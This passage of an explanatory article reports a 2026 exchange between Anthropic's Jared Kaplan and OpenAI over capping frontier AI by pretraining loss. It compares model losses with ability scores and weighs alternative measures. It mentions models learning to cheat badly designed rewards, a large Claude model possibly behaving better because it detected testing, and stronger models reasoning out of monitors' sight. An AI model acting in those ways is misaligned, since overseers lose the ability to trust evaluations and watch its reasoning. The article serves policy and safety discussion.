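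Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's losses and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it does not reflect what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward successful answers and actions. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the figures for OpenAI's models and their scores on an index that Anthropic calculates from many ability tests.

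| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Ability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Pachocki had conceded in his post that reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without lowering its loss.

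Kaplan's second objection is that companies could manipulate the measure. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a developer could adjust its training to make the loss look worse, stay under the limit and sell an equally good product. Making a model do worse on tests of practical ability would usually mean selling a worse model or lying about it.

Kaplan's third argument is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. He offered some evidence that larger pretrained models are easier to align. In automated checks of four recent Claude models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. But the largest was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for that reason. He called the evidence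 preliminary. He also accepted a point in OpenAI's favour, that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

He would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI research is done by AI. This combination would be harder to manipulate than a single number, but also harder to turn into a rule, because companies would have to agree on what to do when the measures conflict.

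Kaplan's proposal does not obviously favour his employer, Anthropic. Anthropic's best public model scores 179.4 on the ability index, slightly above OpenAI's, so a limit on that index might stop Anthropic first. But Anthropic calculated the scores, and it tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the form available to the public. The published losses can't show which company a limit would stop first either, because the companies measured them in different ways. That is why Anthropic's model has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's 0.761, although the two models have similar ability. Both companies have promised to admit outside evaluators. If those evaluators ran the same tests on both companies' unreleased models, a shared limit would no longer depend on each company's own figures.
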